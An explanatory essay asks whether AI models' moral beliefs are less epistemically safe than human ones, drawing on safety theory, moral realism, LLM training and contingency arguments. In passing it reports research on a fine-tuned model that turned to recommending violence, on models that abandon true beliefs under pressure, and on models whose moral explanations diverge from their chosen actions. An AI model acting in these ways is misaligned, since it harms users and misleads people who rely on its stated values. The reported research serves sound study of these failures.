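# Are AI Moral Beliefs Less Modally Safe than Human Moral Beliefs?

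## What it means for a moral belief to be safe

In epistemology, a safe belief is a true belief that could not easily have been false, given the method by which the believer formed it. Safety is a modal property, meaning that it depends on what could have happened as well as on what did. Many epistemologists hold that a person knows something only if their belief in it is safe. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about right and wrong, but engineers could have trained them on other text, with other people judging the results, or from another random starting point. If one of those changes would have turned a model that condemns slavery into one that excuses it, the condemnation seems to be correct only by luck. But people get their moral views from parents, culture and era, and might have acquired different ones. Are the moral beliefs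 of AI systems less safe than those of humans, or do both face the same problem?

The answer may vary with the belief. Almost everyone accepts that it is wrong to be cruel to a child for fun. Almost everyone now accepts that slavery is wrong, though for long stretches of history many educated people did not. Countries and families are still divided over whether a competent dying adult may be helped to die.

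### The safety condition

Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is the usual illustration. A woman glances at a working clock at noon, believes that it is noon, and so knows the time. Suppose instead that the clock had stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief would still be true, but hardly anyone would say that she knows the time. Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, explains the difference by considering what she would have believed if she had looked a minute earlier. At 11:59 the stopped clock would have led her to believe, falsely, that it was noon, and the working clock would not have.

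Philosophers have expressed the idea of safety in several ways. Bogardus's *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) quotes Ernest Sosa's 1999 version, on which a belief is safe if "not easily would S believe that p without it being the case that p", where S is the believer and p is what S believes. Duncan Pritchard's 2005 version uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A world is nearby if things could easily have gone that way. On his version, if someone knows that p, then her belief is true in nearly all, if not all, nearby worlds in which she forms it in the same way. Timothy Williamson wrote in 2000 that if one knows, "one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case".

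These versions differ in how much error they allow. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Sosa and Williamson tolerate no false belief in any close case, while Pritchard tolerates none in the very closest cases and a few in those a little further off. Williamson also resists translating safety into odds, and his *Probability and Danger* (2009) describes it as "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". One of his arguments appeals to ordinary usage, in which a man who was shot was not safe from being shot, however small the chance had been. So if a process were rerun a thousand times with one bad result, that count would not settle whether its output was safe, because safety depends on how close the bad run was to the actual one.

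Williamson's version is also deliberately circular, as Bogardus points out. Whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we would already credit the believer with knowledge. This suits Williamson, who wants to describe the structure of knowledge rather than provide a test for it. But it makes the condition less useful to someone who is unsure whether a machine knows anything and wants it to help them decide.

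All the versions hold the method fixed, and an example from Robert Nozick shows why. A grandmother sees her grandson looking well and judges that he is well. Had he been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, and she would have believed them. It would be odd to conclude that she can't tell he is well by looking, since trusting his parents is a different method. How finely to describe a method is a hard problem. Nozick's own condition on knowledge was sensitivity, which requires that if the belief had been false, the believer would not have held it by the same method.

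### Two ways for a belief to be unsafe

Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019), in *Modal Security*, give a definition of safety that suits moral beliefs better than Sosa's. On their account, our belief that P is safe if we could not easily have had a false belief *as to whether* P by the method we actually used. Sosa's formula covers only cases in which the believer still believes P, so it leaves out cases in which she ends up believing the opposite, which are the ones that worry people about AI. If a retrained model called slavery permissible, Sosa's formula would not count the error, because the model would no longer believe that slavery is wrong.

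On this definition, a belief can be unsafe in two ways. The fact could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, as when the stopped clock shows noon at 11:59, or the believer could easily have come to believe the opposite while the fact stayed the same.

The first way of being unsafe seems impossible for beliefs in the most basic moral truths. Moral features depend on non-moral ones, a relation philosophers call supervenience. If one act is wrong and another is not, they must also differ in some non-moral respect, such as who suffers, who consented or what the agent intended. A case of slavery, for example, could be described completely in non-moral terms, including the buying and selling of people, the forced labour and the violence. If that practice is wrong, then anything matching the description is wrong in every possible world. Clarke-Doane and Baras write such truths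 as conditionals of the form "for all x, if x is F, then x is M", where F is a non-moral description and M a moral predicate. They take these conditionals to be necessary, which means they are true in every possible case, including the nearby ones.

Particular moral judgments, by contrast, can be contingently true. Hitler was wicked, but he might not have been if he had lived a different life. In that case, people would presumably have judged him differently, so their beliefs would have changed along with the facts.

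If the basic moral truths are necessary, a true belief about one of them can be unsafe only in the second way, because the believer could easily have believed otherwise. Sensitivity does not help here, because it concerns what the believer would think if the belief were false. A necessary truth could not be false, and on the standard treatment a condition about an impossible situation is satisfied automatically.

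Hill disagrees in *From Isolation to Skepticism*. He argues that because philosophers reason sensibly about impossible situations all the time, they should admit impossible worlds alongside possible ones. One such world is just like ours in every physical and mental respect, except that torturing babies for fun is not wrong. No impossible world could be closer to ours. If it counts as nearby, everyone's belief that such torture is wrong is unsafe. If even this world is too far away, then on Hill's definition of safety, which resembles Sosa's, every belief in a necessary truth is trivially safe, and the test can't tell such beliefs apart. Clarke-Doane and Baras's definition avoids this second problem, because a believer can still go wrong about a necessary truth by believing its negation. The first problem is harder to dismiss, but it changes little for the comparison between people and machines,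 because a world where the moral facts differ and all beliefs stay the same makes a belief false whether a human or a machine holds it.

### Similar propositions

A belief can also be unsafe because the method behind it gives wrong answers in similar cases. Clarke-Doane and Baras take this point from Williamson and illustrate it with a diner whose rules for working out tips are unreliable in general but happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98, which is $2.00 to the nearest cent. One such rule is to round the bill up to the next ten dollars and take a fifth. It always gives the right tip on $9.98, but on $11.00 it gives $4.00 instead of $2.20. The diner could not easily have been wrong about the $9.98 bill, yet her belief is lucky, because the same rule would have given her the wrong tip on a similar bill. Clarke-Doane and Baras therefore amend the definition: a belief that P is safe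 only if the believer could not easily have had a false belief, by the same method, about *any proposition similar enough to P*.

There are moral cases like that of the tip. Suppose a man judges right and wrong only by what his country's law forbids. The law forbids slavery, so he correctly believes that slavery is wrong, and if the ban is secure, he could hardly be mistaken about it. But the same method would lead him to condemn harmless acts that the law happens to forbid. His belief about slavery is therefore unsafe on the amended definition, and most people would agree that he does not know slavery is wrong.

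Clarke-Doane and Baras say that they have no helpful answer to how similar a case must be to matter for safety, and that Williamson seems to think none is available. *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions* proposes a narrow condition, that a belief is safe if the believer could not easily have believed a false answer to the same question. This handles well a case of Pritchard's that Zhao discusses, in which a man works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that produces random numbers and gets 156. The answer is a necessary truth, but his belief is unsafe because he could as easily have read 157. The proposal also fits yes-or-no moral questions well, since the false answer to "Is slavery wrong?" is "no".

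Whether we use the narrow reading or a wider one affects how people and machines compare. On the narrow reading, a model that would condemn slavery after any plausible retraining holds a safe belief about slavery, even if its view of assisted dying would change. On a wide reading, that instability could make the belief about slavery unsafe too, if the two questions are similar enough and the model answers both by the same method. Zhao argues that no reading gets every case right, because any reading wide enough to exclude lucky beliefs also excludes some real knowledge. For moral beliefs, it seems best to apply the narrow reading first, then treat errors on similar questions as a further reason for doubt, which weakens as the questions become less alike.

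### Moral realism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. For a realist, slavery would be wrong even if everyone approved of it.

Safety matters most to moral realists, who hold that moral truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes. If it depended on the attitudes of a community or of each believer, a different upbringing would have changed the truth along with the belief, and the person might have been no more mistaken than before. If realism is true, a different upbringing changes only the belief, so whenever beliefs about a moral question diverge, someone is mistaken. This is why the arguments that Clarke-Doane and Baras examine target moral beliefs "construed realistically".

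Many philosophers who believe in moral facts also think that these facts cause nothing, which makes the worry more serious. Hill compares moral beliefs with his belief that the mug on his desk is black. The mug's colour helps to produce the belief, and a mug of another colour would have produced a different one. If wrongness has no such influence, it can't keep moral beliefs accurate in this way. A realist who accepts this needs another way to show that moral beliefs aren't true merely by accident, and safety is an obvious candidate. Moral beliefs can be safe without being caused by moral facts, provided that the facts could not have been otherwise and the believers could not easily have thought otherwise. The realist's case then rests on the second condition, so evidence that moral beliefs depend on accidents in how they were formed bears directly on it.

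### How a language model comes by its verdicts

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* describes these billions or even trillions of parameters as holding a statistical representation of language, drawn for modern models from a sizable share of the internet. Training starts with random weights. The developer's software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes are penalized most. It adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely next time, and repeats the process over an enormous quantity of text.

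This first stage, pretraining, is the first point at which a model's moral verdicts could have gone otherwise. The model learns to predict a body of text, called the corpus. Its predictions are not scored directly on truth, so a sermon defending slavery and a speech denouncing it both count simply as text to predict. What the model absorbs about slavery depends on how much of each kind of writing the corpus contains and what text appears alongside it. Some evidence suggests that moral concepts take shape at this stage. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six simple classifiers to detect six kinds of moral content, such as care and fairness, in the internal states of openly available models. The directions they found overlapped far more than those for a matched set of non-moral concepts (an average similarity of 0.26 against 0.013),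 and the overlap appeared early in pretraining. The pattern also held across architectures and sizes, which is slight evidence against the idea that everything about a model's morality could have been different. But models with the same arrangement of concepts could still reach opposite verdicts, much as two people can share the concept of loyalty and disagree about what it requires.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through post-training. They train it to imitate example answers, then have raters judge the answers it produces. They use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer, and they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Another model can replace the human raters and judge answers against a list of principles that the developer has written.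 Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, holds that the ethics of present systems depends wholly on the corpus, the designers' principles and this procedure. Post-training is the second point at which things could have gone differently, since the developer might have hired raters with other views or written other principles. It can also weaken values the model acquired earlier. For example, *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training for helpfulness eroded compassionate values that earlier training text had instilled, though it also made the model more likely to admit uncertainty.

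The third point is the seed, a number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs that share their text, raters and principles but differ in seed will end with different weights. The resulting models may still give the same moral verdicts, though experiments would have to show how often they do. A developer can give reasons, perhaps even moral ones, for a choice of text or principles, but nobody has a moral reason to prefer one seed to another, and this difference matters for safety.

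### The objection to AI moral knowledge

Philosophers first raised doubts of this kind about human beings. In the best-known version, as Dale and Saad describe it in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, debunkers contend that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that shows them to be epistemically defective. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that such a history does not by itself cast doubt on safety. If evolution was bound to give us a belief, as debunkers sometimes say, then we could not easily have believed otherwise. They concede that this reasoning does not apply if the process could easily have run differently. Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2012 that cultural evolution could easily have done so, since the same type of process may "easily result in divergent moral systems" in different societies.

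The objection to AI moral beliefs has the same form, with training in place of cultural evolution. It is a contingency argument, an argument that a belief is not knowledge because a different upbringing or training would have produced a different one. An example from Clarke-Doane and Baras shows why this is persuasive. Someone learns that she has taken a pill that unpredictably causes either a belief or its opposite. She now has good reason to stop trusting the belief, even though she has learned nothing about whether it is true. If a random seed determined an AI's moral verdict, the seed would be very similar to that pill.

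The objector also assumes, for the sake of argument, that models have moral beliefs. Lu, for one, denies that current models engage in moral reasoning, but the objector can set that dispute aside and argue as follows.

1. A moral belief is knowledge only if it is safe: the believer could not easily have reached a false belief, by the same method, on the same question or one similar enough.
2. A model's moral beliefs result from training on a particular text, with particular raters and principles, from a particular seed.
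3. At least one of these could easily have been different, and the model would then have reached the opposite verdict on the same question or on one similar enough.
4. The model would still have formed that verdict by the same method.
5. Moral truth does not depend on how anyone trains a model, so the opposite verdict would have been false wherever the actual one is true.
6. Therefore the model's moral beliefs are not safe, and they are not knowledge.

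## Choosing the believer, the method and the nearby cases

The phrases "the model", "the same method" and "easily" are still imprecise in these premises. Depending on how we read them, a model's belief can count as safe or unsafe given the same facts about its training, and so can a person's belief given the same facts about their childhood.

Three test beliefs, about cruelty, slavery and assisted dying, help keep the choices concrete. It is hard to think of an upbringing or a body of text that would reverse the verdict on cruelty, so a standard that counts even this belief as unsafe is probably too strict. Verdicts on slavery are useful for testing how much era matters. Assisted dying divides people who share an era and often a household, so small differences in upbringing or training may be enough to change the verdict.

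Assisted dying can serve as a test case even though people disagree about the answer. If a believer could easily have ended up on either side using the same method, their belief is unsafe even if it is correct.

### Whether a model has moral beliefs

The easiest argument that models have beliefs is too simple, according to *Are language models rational?* (2024). The argument is that a chatbot can name the capital of France, so it knows the capital, and knowledge is a kind of belief. In the moral case it would also be circular, because whether models have moral knowledge is the point in dispute. Its supporters would have to show that a model has internal states that are defective when untrue, as beliefs are, unlike other representations such as daydreams.

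Pretraining does not score predictions on truth, so it may not give a model any state that is correct only if it is true. Post-training comes closer when raters mark down factual errors, but on moral questions raters can only apply their own moral views, which a realist distinguishes from the moral truth. Parents also correct their children by their own moral views, however, and we don't conclude that children have no moral beliefs.

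Two objections imply that a language model has no moral beliefs to call safe or unsafe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that prints "slavery is wrong" has claimed nothing and so has expressed no belief. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes the second objection, which is that next-token prediction fully explains why a model appears to assert things, so we don't need beliefs to explain it. That reasoning would also rule out human beliefs. A complete account of someone's neurons might explain everything she says, but we would still credit her with beliefs, because that is how we predict what she will say and do next.

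Researchers can measure this kind of predictive success. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three areas and gave models 16 differently worded prompts about each case. The questions were whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Models had to give a probability in response to some prompts and make a decision or a bet in response to others. Smolin and Wilder used the answers to some prompts to infer a single number, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the answers to the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions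 were much less accurate for weaker models.

This is decent evidence that the best models have something that works like a belief about matters of fact. It is weaker evidence that they have something that works like a moral belief, since every case had a plain factual answer. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein think models have internal representations of the world, but find the evidence for a full psychology of beliefs and desires inconclusive. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but doubt that the usual experiments measure them correctly.

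Deciding whether a model believes something requires a standard for belief, and the proposed standards range from lenient to unattainable. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural standard from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if, when asked directly, it consistently says so or says things consistent with it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) define a stricter kind of belief, which requires the model also to believe everything that follows logically from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. No human has beliefs of that kind. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as the marks of a belief-like state. Accuracy is little help in ethics, because nobody can score moral answers without first deciding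 which are right.

This report uses a working test that falls between these. A model has a moral belief if its verdict stays the same when the question is reworded and guides its further answers. A model that passes condemns slavery whether the user asks about "slavery", about owning another person, or about a merchant who bought captives. It also objects when an employer asks for help drafting a contract that binds a worker for life with no right to leave. A model that condemns slavery in the abstract but drafts the contract fails the test, because it has only a habit of saying the right thing.

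Models do not always pass. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as a different location, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range (4% to 13%) that changed when the models were simply asked the same question again. Retelling the story in a plainer first-person voice or in the third person changed 24.3%. How the task was set out mattered even more. Verdicts agreed across all three set-ups in only 35.7% of cases. The models are older than today's best, and the changes clustered in ambiguous quarrels, so the results are weak evidence about judgments on cruelty or slavery. They do suggest that a model may have no settled view on a hard case such as assisted dying.

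Some models also fail the second half of the test. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compared the moral explanations of 13 models with the actions they chose, and found that some gave mature-sounding justifications that their choices did not live up to.

If a model's verdict changes when the question is reworded, it fails the working test. This shows that it has no settled belief, not that it has an unsafe one. The contingency argument is about whether different training would have produced a different belief, and rewording a question put to one set of weights does not test that.

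The test deliberately leaves out resistance to pressure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, pushed models to abandon basic facts without offering specific evidence against them. They might tell a model that friends must trust each other, for example, and then insist that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. In some conversations models gave way even on 2 + 2 = 4, although some newer models held out longer. They conclude that these commitments lack the protection people give their core beliefs, the ones around which they organize everything else. But people would also drop many of their beliefs fairly quickly, such as where a friend lives, and these are still beliefs. How easily someone could talk a model out of its verdict today is a question about present danger, separate from how the model was trained.

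### Who the believer is

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, survey the entities that might have a model's mental states, if there are any. One is the model itself, the function that its architecture and weights define. Another is the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware runs it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes "quasi-beliefs" to chatbots and locates these quasi-beliefs in a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread. He rejects the model as the believer partly because the same weights can behave very differently in different contexts.

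Some experimental evidence supports this. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, and each time asked repeatedly for a probability after the reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences in the preceding reasoning. So two conversations with the same weights can end in different beliefs.

For the contingency argument, though, the weights are the natural choice of believer, because training affects every conversation at once. But the same weights can produce a villain who approves of cruelty, and we don't attribute a villain's opinions to the actor who plays him. On the account Beckmann and Butlin describe, post-training makes the helpful assistant the default character. So a moral belief belongs to the model if the assistant expresses it in nearly every conversation.

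A training run that starts from another seed is a less clear case. It could be the same believer turning out differently, or a different believer, as a different child would be. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a related case, in which a chat service switches models halfway through a conversation. The new model can't use the old model's internal states, so it has to process the transcript from the start and build its own. They conclude that the conversation involves two minds, one after the other. If changing the weights replaces one mind with another even in mid-conversation, two separately trained models are surely two minds.

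If we identify a model with its weights, the objection to AI moral knowledge seems to fail. A model that excused slavery after different training would be a different model from the one that condemns it. But any change in training, whether of text, raters or seed, changes the weights, so on this view nothing about training could make a model's belief unsafe. A person's upbringing could still make her beliefs unsafe, because a child adopted by another family is still the same child and may grow up with different moral views. To treat models and people alike, we would have to identify a person with her adult mind, and then her upbringing couldn't make her beliefs unsafe either.

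The protection also doesn't rule out luck. Suppose a bin holds faulty calculators, each of which always gives the same answer to 12 × 13, though the answer varies between calculators. You draw one that shows 156, the correct answer. That calculator could not easily have shown anything else, but you were lucky, because you could easily have drawn another. Someone who asks a chatbot about assisted dying is in much the same position if the developer could as easily have released a model with the opposite view.

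A better approach is to adapt a method philosophers already use for necessary truths. In 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, Hawthorne describes a refinement of the safety condition on which we look at "epistemic counterparts", beliefs formed in relevantly similar ways in relevantly similar circumstances, even if their content differs a little. We can extend the idea to believers. A model's counterparts are the models its developer could easily have trained and released in its place. A person's counterparts are the same child raised differently and, if we count models trained from other random seeds, the siblings her parents might have had instead. Some training runs come closer than others to producing the same believer. Two runs that start from one pretrained model and differ only in post-training are like one child sent to two schools.

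A product line, such as everything sold under the name ChatGPT, is too loose a grouping to treat as one believer for this purpose. Its views have changed over time, so the fair comparison would be with a newspaper rather than a person.

If the counterparts are restricted to models that a developer would have released, the released model's condemnation of slavery is safer than training alone would make it, because a developer that tests its models would presumably discard one that excused slavery. Hawthorne describes a similar case, in which a traveller looks at the only real barn in a district full of fake ones, and the angel Gabriel would remove any fake before it could fool him. The traveller's belief is safe on either view of the case, but Pritchard would give the angel all the credit for its safety. Hawthorne replies that the traveller's eyesight also contributes a good deal, since he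 would not mistake his shoes for a barn.

### The method and its grain

The way someone forms a belief can be described broadly or narrowly, and each description picks out a different method. Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing among these methods the generality problem. In an example Zhao discusses, Mia walks into a soccer bar and asks a customer how a match ended, and he correctly tells her it was a tie. The fans in this bar are reliable about who won or tied but often wrong about the exact score. Mia could easily have gone wrong if her method is "believing a customer in this bar", because the customer might have given her an exact score instead, but not easily if her method is "believing a customer who says it was a tie".

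As Clarke-Doane and Baras point out, philosophers first raised this problem against theories that define justified belief by the reliability of the process behind it, but arguably every serious theory of knowledge faces some version of it. It is therefore not a special problem for people who worry about machines. Choosing a method also involves the trade-off that Zhao found in choosing similar propositions. Defining methods narrowly lets lucky beliefs count as safe, while defining them broadly makes it very hard to know anything.

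We can describe a woman's method for forming the belief that slavery is wrong coarsely or finely. The coarse description might be "believing what I was taught", which leaves obvious room for error because her teachers could have taught her something else, at least in another time or place. The fine description is "reflection", meaning that she thinks about what slavery does to people and concludes that it is wrong. For a model with the same belief, the coarse description is "training on this text", which lets the seed and the raters vary. (Without the word "this", the text can vary too.) The fine description is "computing an answer with these weights", which lets almost nothing vary except the small randomness with which a chatbot picks its words.

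Calling a person's method "reflection" can mislead, because reflection in general can easily go wrong. Educated people in slaveholding societies reflected too, and many concluded that slavery was acceptable. The method becomes fine-grained only when we add "starting from the convictions I now have", just as the model's method is "computing with *these* weights".

There is good reason to describe the method finely. Nozick's grandmother knows by looking, even though she might have relied on her family's word instead. Similarly, one might say, the woman now relies on her own judgment, and how she acquired it doesn't matter. But suppose someone's moral convictions came from the pill that unpredictably causes either a belief or its opposite. She too can reflect from her current convictions, and she will reach the same verdict each time. On the fine description her belief is therefore safe, although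 it is a textbook case of luck.

A coarse description of the method counts the belief caused by the pill as unsafe, but it also groups together too many other beliefs. "What I was taught" covers multiplication as well as manners, religion and politics. If one mistaken lesson were enough to make the method unreliable, nobody would know anything they learned at school. "Training on this text" has the same problem, since it covers a model's beliefs about chemistry as well as ethics.

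Neither grain is right for every purpose, so it seems best to ask the safety question at both and report both answers. The comparison requires describing people and machines at the same grain. However fine the description, a method must not include the verdict itself, as "believing a customer who says it was a tie" does. Otherwise any true belief about a necessary truth would be safe.

### Which alternatives are near

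Philosophers who agree that safety concerns nearby cases often mean different things by "nearby". 3:16 AM reports Hawthorne's list of the options, which include danger, physical chance, similarity between possible worlds, and normality. He finds problems with most of them. If every tiny physical chance counted, hardly any belief about the future would be safe, because there is always some chance of a freak accident. Similarity is also a problem, because very small physical differences can have strange large-scale effects. AI training is an extreme case of this, since two runs that differ only in their random seed may end with entirely different weights.

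"Easily" is also ambiguous. Hawthorne notes that safety theorists use it to talk about, roughly, whether things would have gone wrong in nearby situations, rather than about effort. In their sense, a developer could easily have ended up with a different model by typing a different seed before the run began. In the effort sense, the developer could not easily get a different model now, because retraining a large one is expensive.

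We can judge how close an alternative training run is to the actual one by how much of the difference the developer's plans left open. A different random seed is the nearest case, since nobody planned on a particular one. A slightly different sample of the same websites and books, or other raters from the same hiring pool, would be the next nearest. Raters with a markedly different moral outlook, or principles that express different values, are further away because a developer usually chooses these on purpose. Text mainly from another culture is further still for a company that wants a general assistant for its own market. Text from another century is the furthest. Researchers can test how much the text matters by building a period model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, but nobody would have produced a commercial assistant that way by accident.

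Cases for people can be ordered in a similar way. The nearest cases differ only in small accidents of development or in which genes combined at conception. Cases with another teacher or set of friends are further away, followed by other parents in the same town, another culture, and finally another era. Many philosophers would add that a woman born in 1980 could not have been born in 1780, because a child born then would have been someone else.

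How near a case is doesn't determine how much it changes the verdicts. Training with another random seed may change no verdicts, while training on another century's text may reverse several. A flip rate, the share of comparable cases that produce the opposite verdict, therefore means little unless we know how near those cases are.

The table sets the main influences on a model beside their closest human equivalents.

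| In a model | In a person | What they share | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Genes and chance events | Nobody picks either for its moral content. | Natural selection shaped human genes and may have favoured some moral feelings over others, while a seed is an arbitrary number. A developer can rerun training, but nobody can rerun a childhood. |
| Pretraining text | Culture and era | Each supplies moral concepts and a range of opinions. | A model takes in writing from many cultures and centuries at once. A person grows up mostly in one, and learns from living with people as well as from their words. |
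| Raters | Parents and teachers | Each encourages some answers and discourages others. | Parents usually come before books, whereas raters come after the model has absorbed its text. Raters judge single answers, while parents also explain, set an example and live with the results. |
| Later fine-tuning (further training on new examples) | Persuasion in adult life | Each can change a settled view. | An adult can consider a reason and reject it. Fine-tuning alters the weights directly and gives the model nothing to reject. |

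Fine-tuning an AI and persuading a human are the least comparable pair. Beckmann and Butlin describe how researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, after which the model expressed anti-human views and recommended violence in answer to unrelated questions. It is hard to imagine an adult's whole outlook turning malicious because he had practised writing insecure code. The conversational pressure that Sokol and colleagues applied is closer to persuasion, but it does not change the model's weights, so a conversation with another user starts from the old view.

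### When the grains don't match

Suppose a woman and a model both believe that slavery is wrong. We describe her method as reflection from her current convictions, and the model's as training on text that somebody selected. Under these descriptions, her belief counts as safe because she is very unlikely to start approving of slavery by reasoning from those convictions, while the model's looks unsafe because somebody could have selected other text.

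If the descriptions are swapped, the woman's method is believing what her elders taught her, and the model's is computing an answer with its weights. The model's belief then comes out safe, because with the same weights it will condemn slavery again tomorrow, while hers looks unsafe, because elders elsewhere have taught the opposite. Only the descriptions of their methods differ between the two comparisons.

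Comparing alternatives at unequal distances causes the same distortion. A critic might point to a model trained on nineteenth-century text and then ask whether the woman's sister also condemns slavery. The sister almost certainly does, but she is a near alternative and the period model is a remote one. A fair comparison would pair the period model with a person who grew up in the nineteenth century, perhaps in a slaveholding family, and the sister with the same model under a different random seed.

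These mismatches are easy to make because we experience our own convictions as conclusions we have reasons for, but we see a model's convictions as the output of a process that somebody else ran.

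## Whether a contingent past makes a present belief unsafe

Critics of religion used the contingency argument long before it was applied to AI. Bogardus (2013), in *The Problem Of Contingency For Religious Belief*, finds an early form in Xenophanes, who remarked that if horses could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses. John Stuart Mill applied the argument to individuals in *On Liberty*. He complained that most people trust the opinions of their own party, church or class and never worry that "mere accident" decided which opinions they trust. He argued that the same causes that made a man a churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

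The philosopher of religion John Hick observed in 1997 that a child of devout Muslims in Pakistan will very probably be a Muslim, and a child of devout Christians in Mexico a Catholic, because the surrounding culture instils the belief. He concluded that people should be suspicious of beliefs they acquired in this way, and he gave up the ones he had grown up with. Philip Kitcher made a stronger claim in 2011. He wrote that if Christians had been born among Aboriginal Australians, they would believe in the Dreamtime of Aboriginal tradition "with just the same convictions" as they now believe in the Resurrection. He thought we should trust neither doctrine, because early teaching instils both in the same way.

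Mill's argument applies to a model if we replace his two cities with two groups of raters. A model that supports assisted dying after training with one group might have opposed it after training with the other.

### Different beliefs and false beliefs

The simplest version of the argument goes straight from "you would have believed something else if you had grown up elsewhere" to "you don't know". Alvin Plantinga, a Christian philosopher who took Hick to be arguing this way, replied that he believes he was born in Michigan and would not believe it if he had been born in Madagascar. But he plainly knows where he was born, so the conclusion can't follow from that premise alone. Plantinga also turned the argument on Hick, a religious pluralist (roughly, someone who thinks no single religion has the whole truth). Pluralism has never been widely popular, and Hick would probably not have held it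 if he had been born in Madagascar.

Hick replied that nobody had raised him as a pluralist and that he was suspicious only of beliefs instilled in childhood. Bogardus thinks that considering the method behind a belief also answers the birthplace example. Had Plantinga been born in Madagascar, he would have trusted his parents about his birthplace, as he did in Michigan, and they would have correctly told him it was Madagascar. The same method would have given him a different belief that was also true. But a person's birthplace has no bearing on whether the Resurrection happened, so if trusting one's parents leads to belief in it in one country and disbelief in another, it leads to error in one of them.

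A belief is unsafe if the method that produced it could easily have led to a false belief, not merely a different one. To tell these cases apart, Bogardus suggests changing facts about the believer that shouldn't bear on the question, keeping the method the same, and seeing whether the resulting belief could easily be false. This test divides a chatbot's beliefs in the same way as Plantinga's. If another company had trained the chatbot, it would presumably name that company as its maker, and it would be right. If other raters had trained it to oppose assisted dying, then on a realist view it would be mistaken either in that case or in the actual one.

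### The argument in terms of safety

Bogardus decides that the argument is better read as a complaint about safety than about sensitivity, because Mill and Kitcher imagine the same causes, or the same kind of teaching, at work somewhere else. Neither asks what a Christian would believe if Christianity were false. Bogardus's safety version is roughly as follows.

1. If you had been born and raised in another time or place, and had formed your religious beliefs by the method you actually used, you might easily have believed something that is false by your own lights.
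2. Therefore you did not form your religious beliefs safely.
3. Therefore your religious beliefs are not knowledge.

"By your own lights" means judged by what you now believe, so a critic can make the argument without first settling who is right. Someone who supports assisted dying has to admit that, by her own lights, she would have been wrong if a stricter family had raised her, and an opponent has to admit the same about a more permissive family.

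The conclusion is not specific to religion. Plantinga pointed out that his belief that racial intolerance is wrong would seem to fail too, though Bogardus suggests on Hick's behalf that such a belief usually rests on reflection and not on upbringing alone.

Bogardus thinks both inferences are invalid. He challenges the last one with the case of an atomic clock that is about to fail, which he takes to show that knowledge doesn't require safety. His objection to the inference from the first line to the second matters more for models, because it concerns whether a past danger can make a present belief unsafe.

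### Dangers that have passed

You drive home over the Homeward Bridge, as you always do. Earlier that day, some teenagers tried to set off explosives underneath it. They nearly succeeded, but their matches were wet. If the explosives had gone off, the bridge would have been unsound by the time you reached it. Yet it was as sturdy as ever when you crossed, and it was a safe way home.

In the second case, which concerns belief, a villain has poisoned the world's water with a drug that makes all mental faculties unreliable. A nurse in the maternity ward gave you the only dose of the antidote. If you had been born anywhere else, you would have been drugged, and the same faculties would have given you false beliefs. But your faculties work perfectly well, and the beliefs you form with them are in no danger of being false. So your beliefs can be safe even though you would easily have formed false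 ones if you had been born elsewhere.

Bogardus had made the same point a year earlier in *Knowledge Under Threat*, where he held that something can be unsafe at one time and safe at another. Someone who finds a gas mask just as poison gas slides under the door was in grave danger a moment ago and is safe now. One of his cases about belief is Juan Comesaña's Halloween party. Judy stands at a crossroads and sends guests to the party down the left-hand road. If Michael turns up, she is to give him the same directions and then phone the host, who will move the party elsewhere. A guest seriously considers dressing as Michael but decides against it. Comesaña thought the guest knows where the party is although his belief is unsafe. Bogardus replies that the belief was unsafe only while the guest might still have put on the costume.

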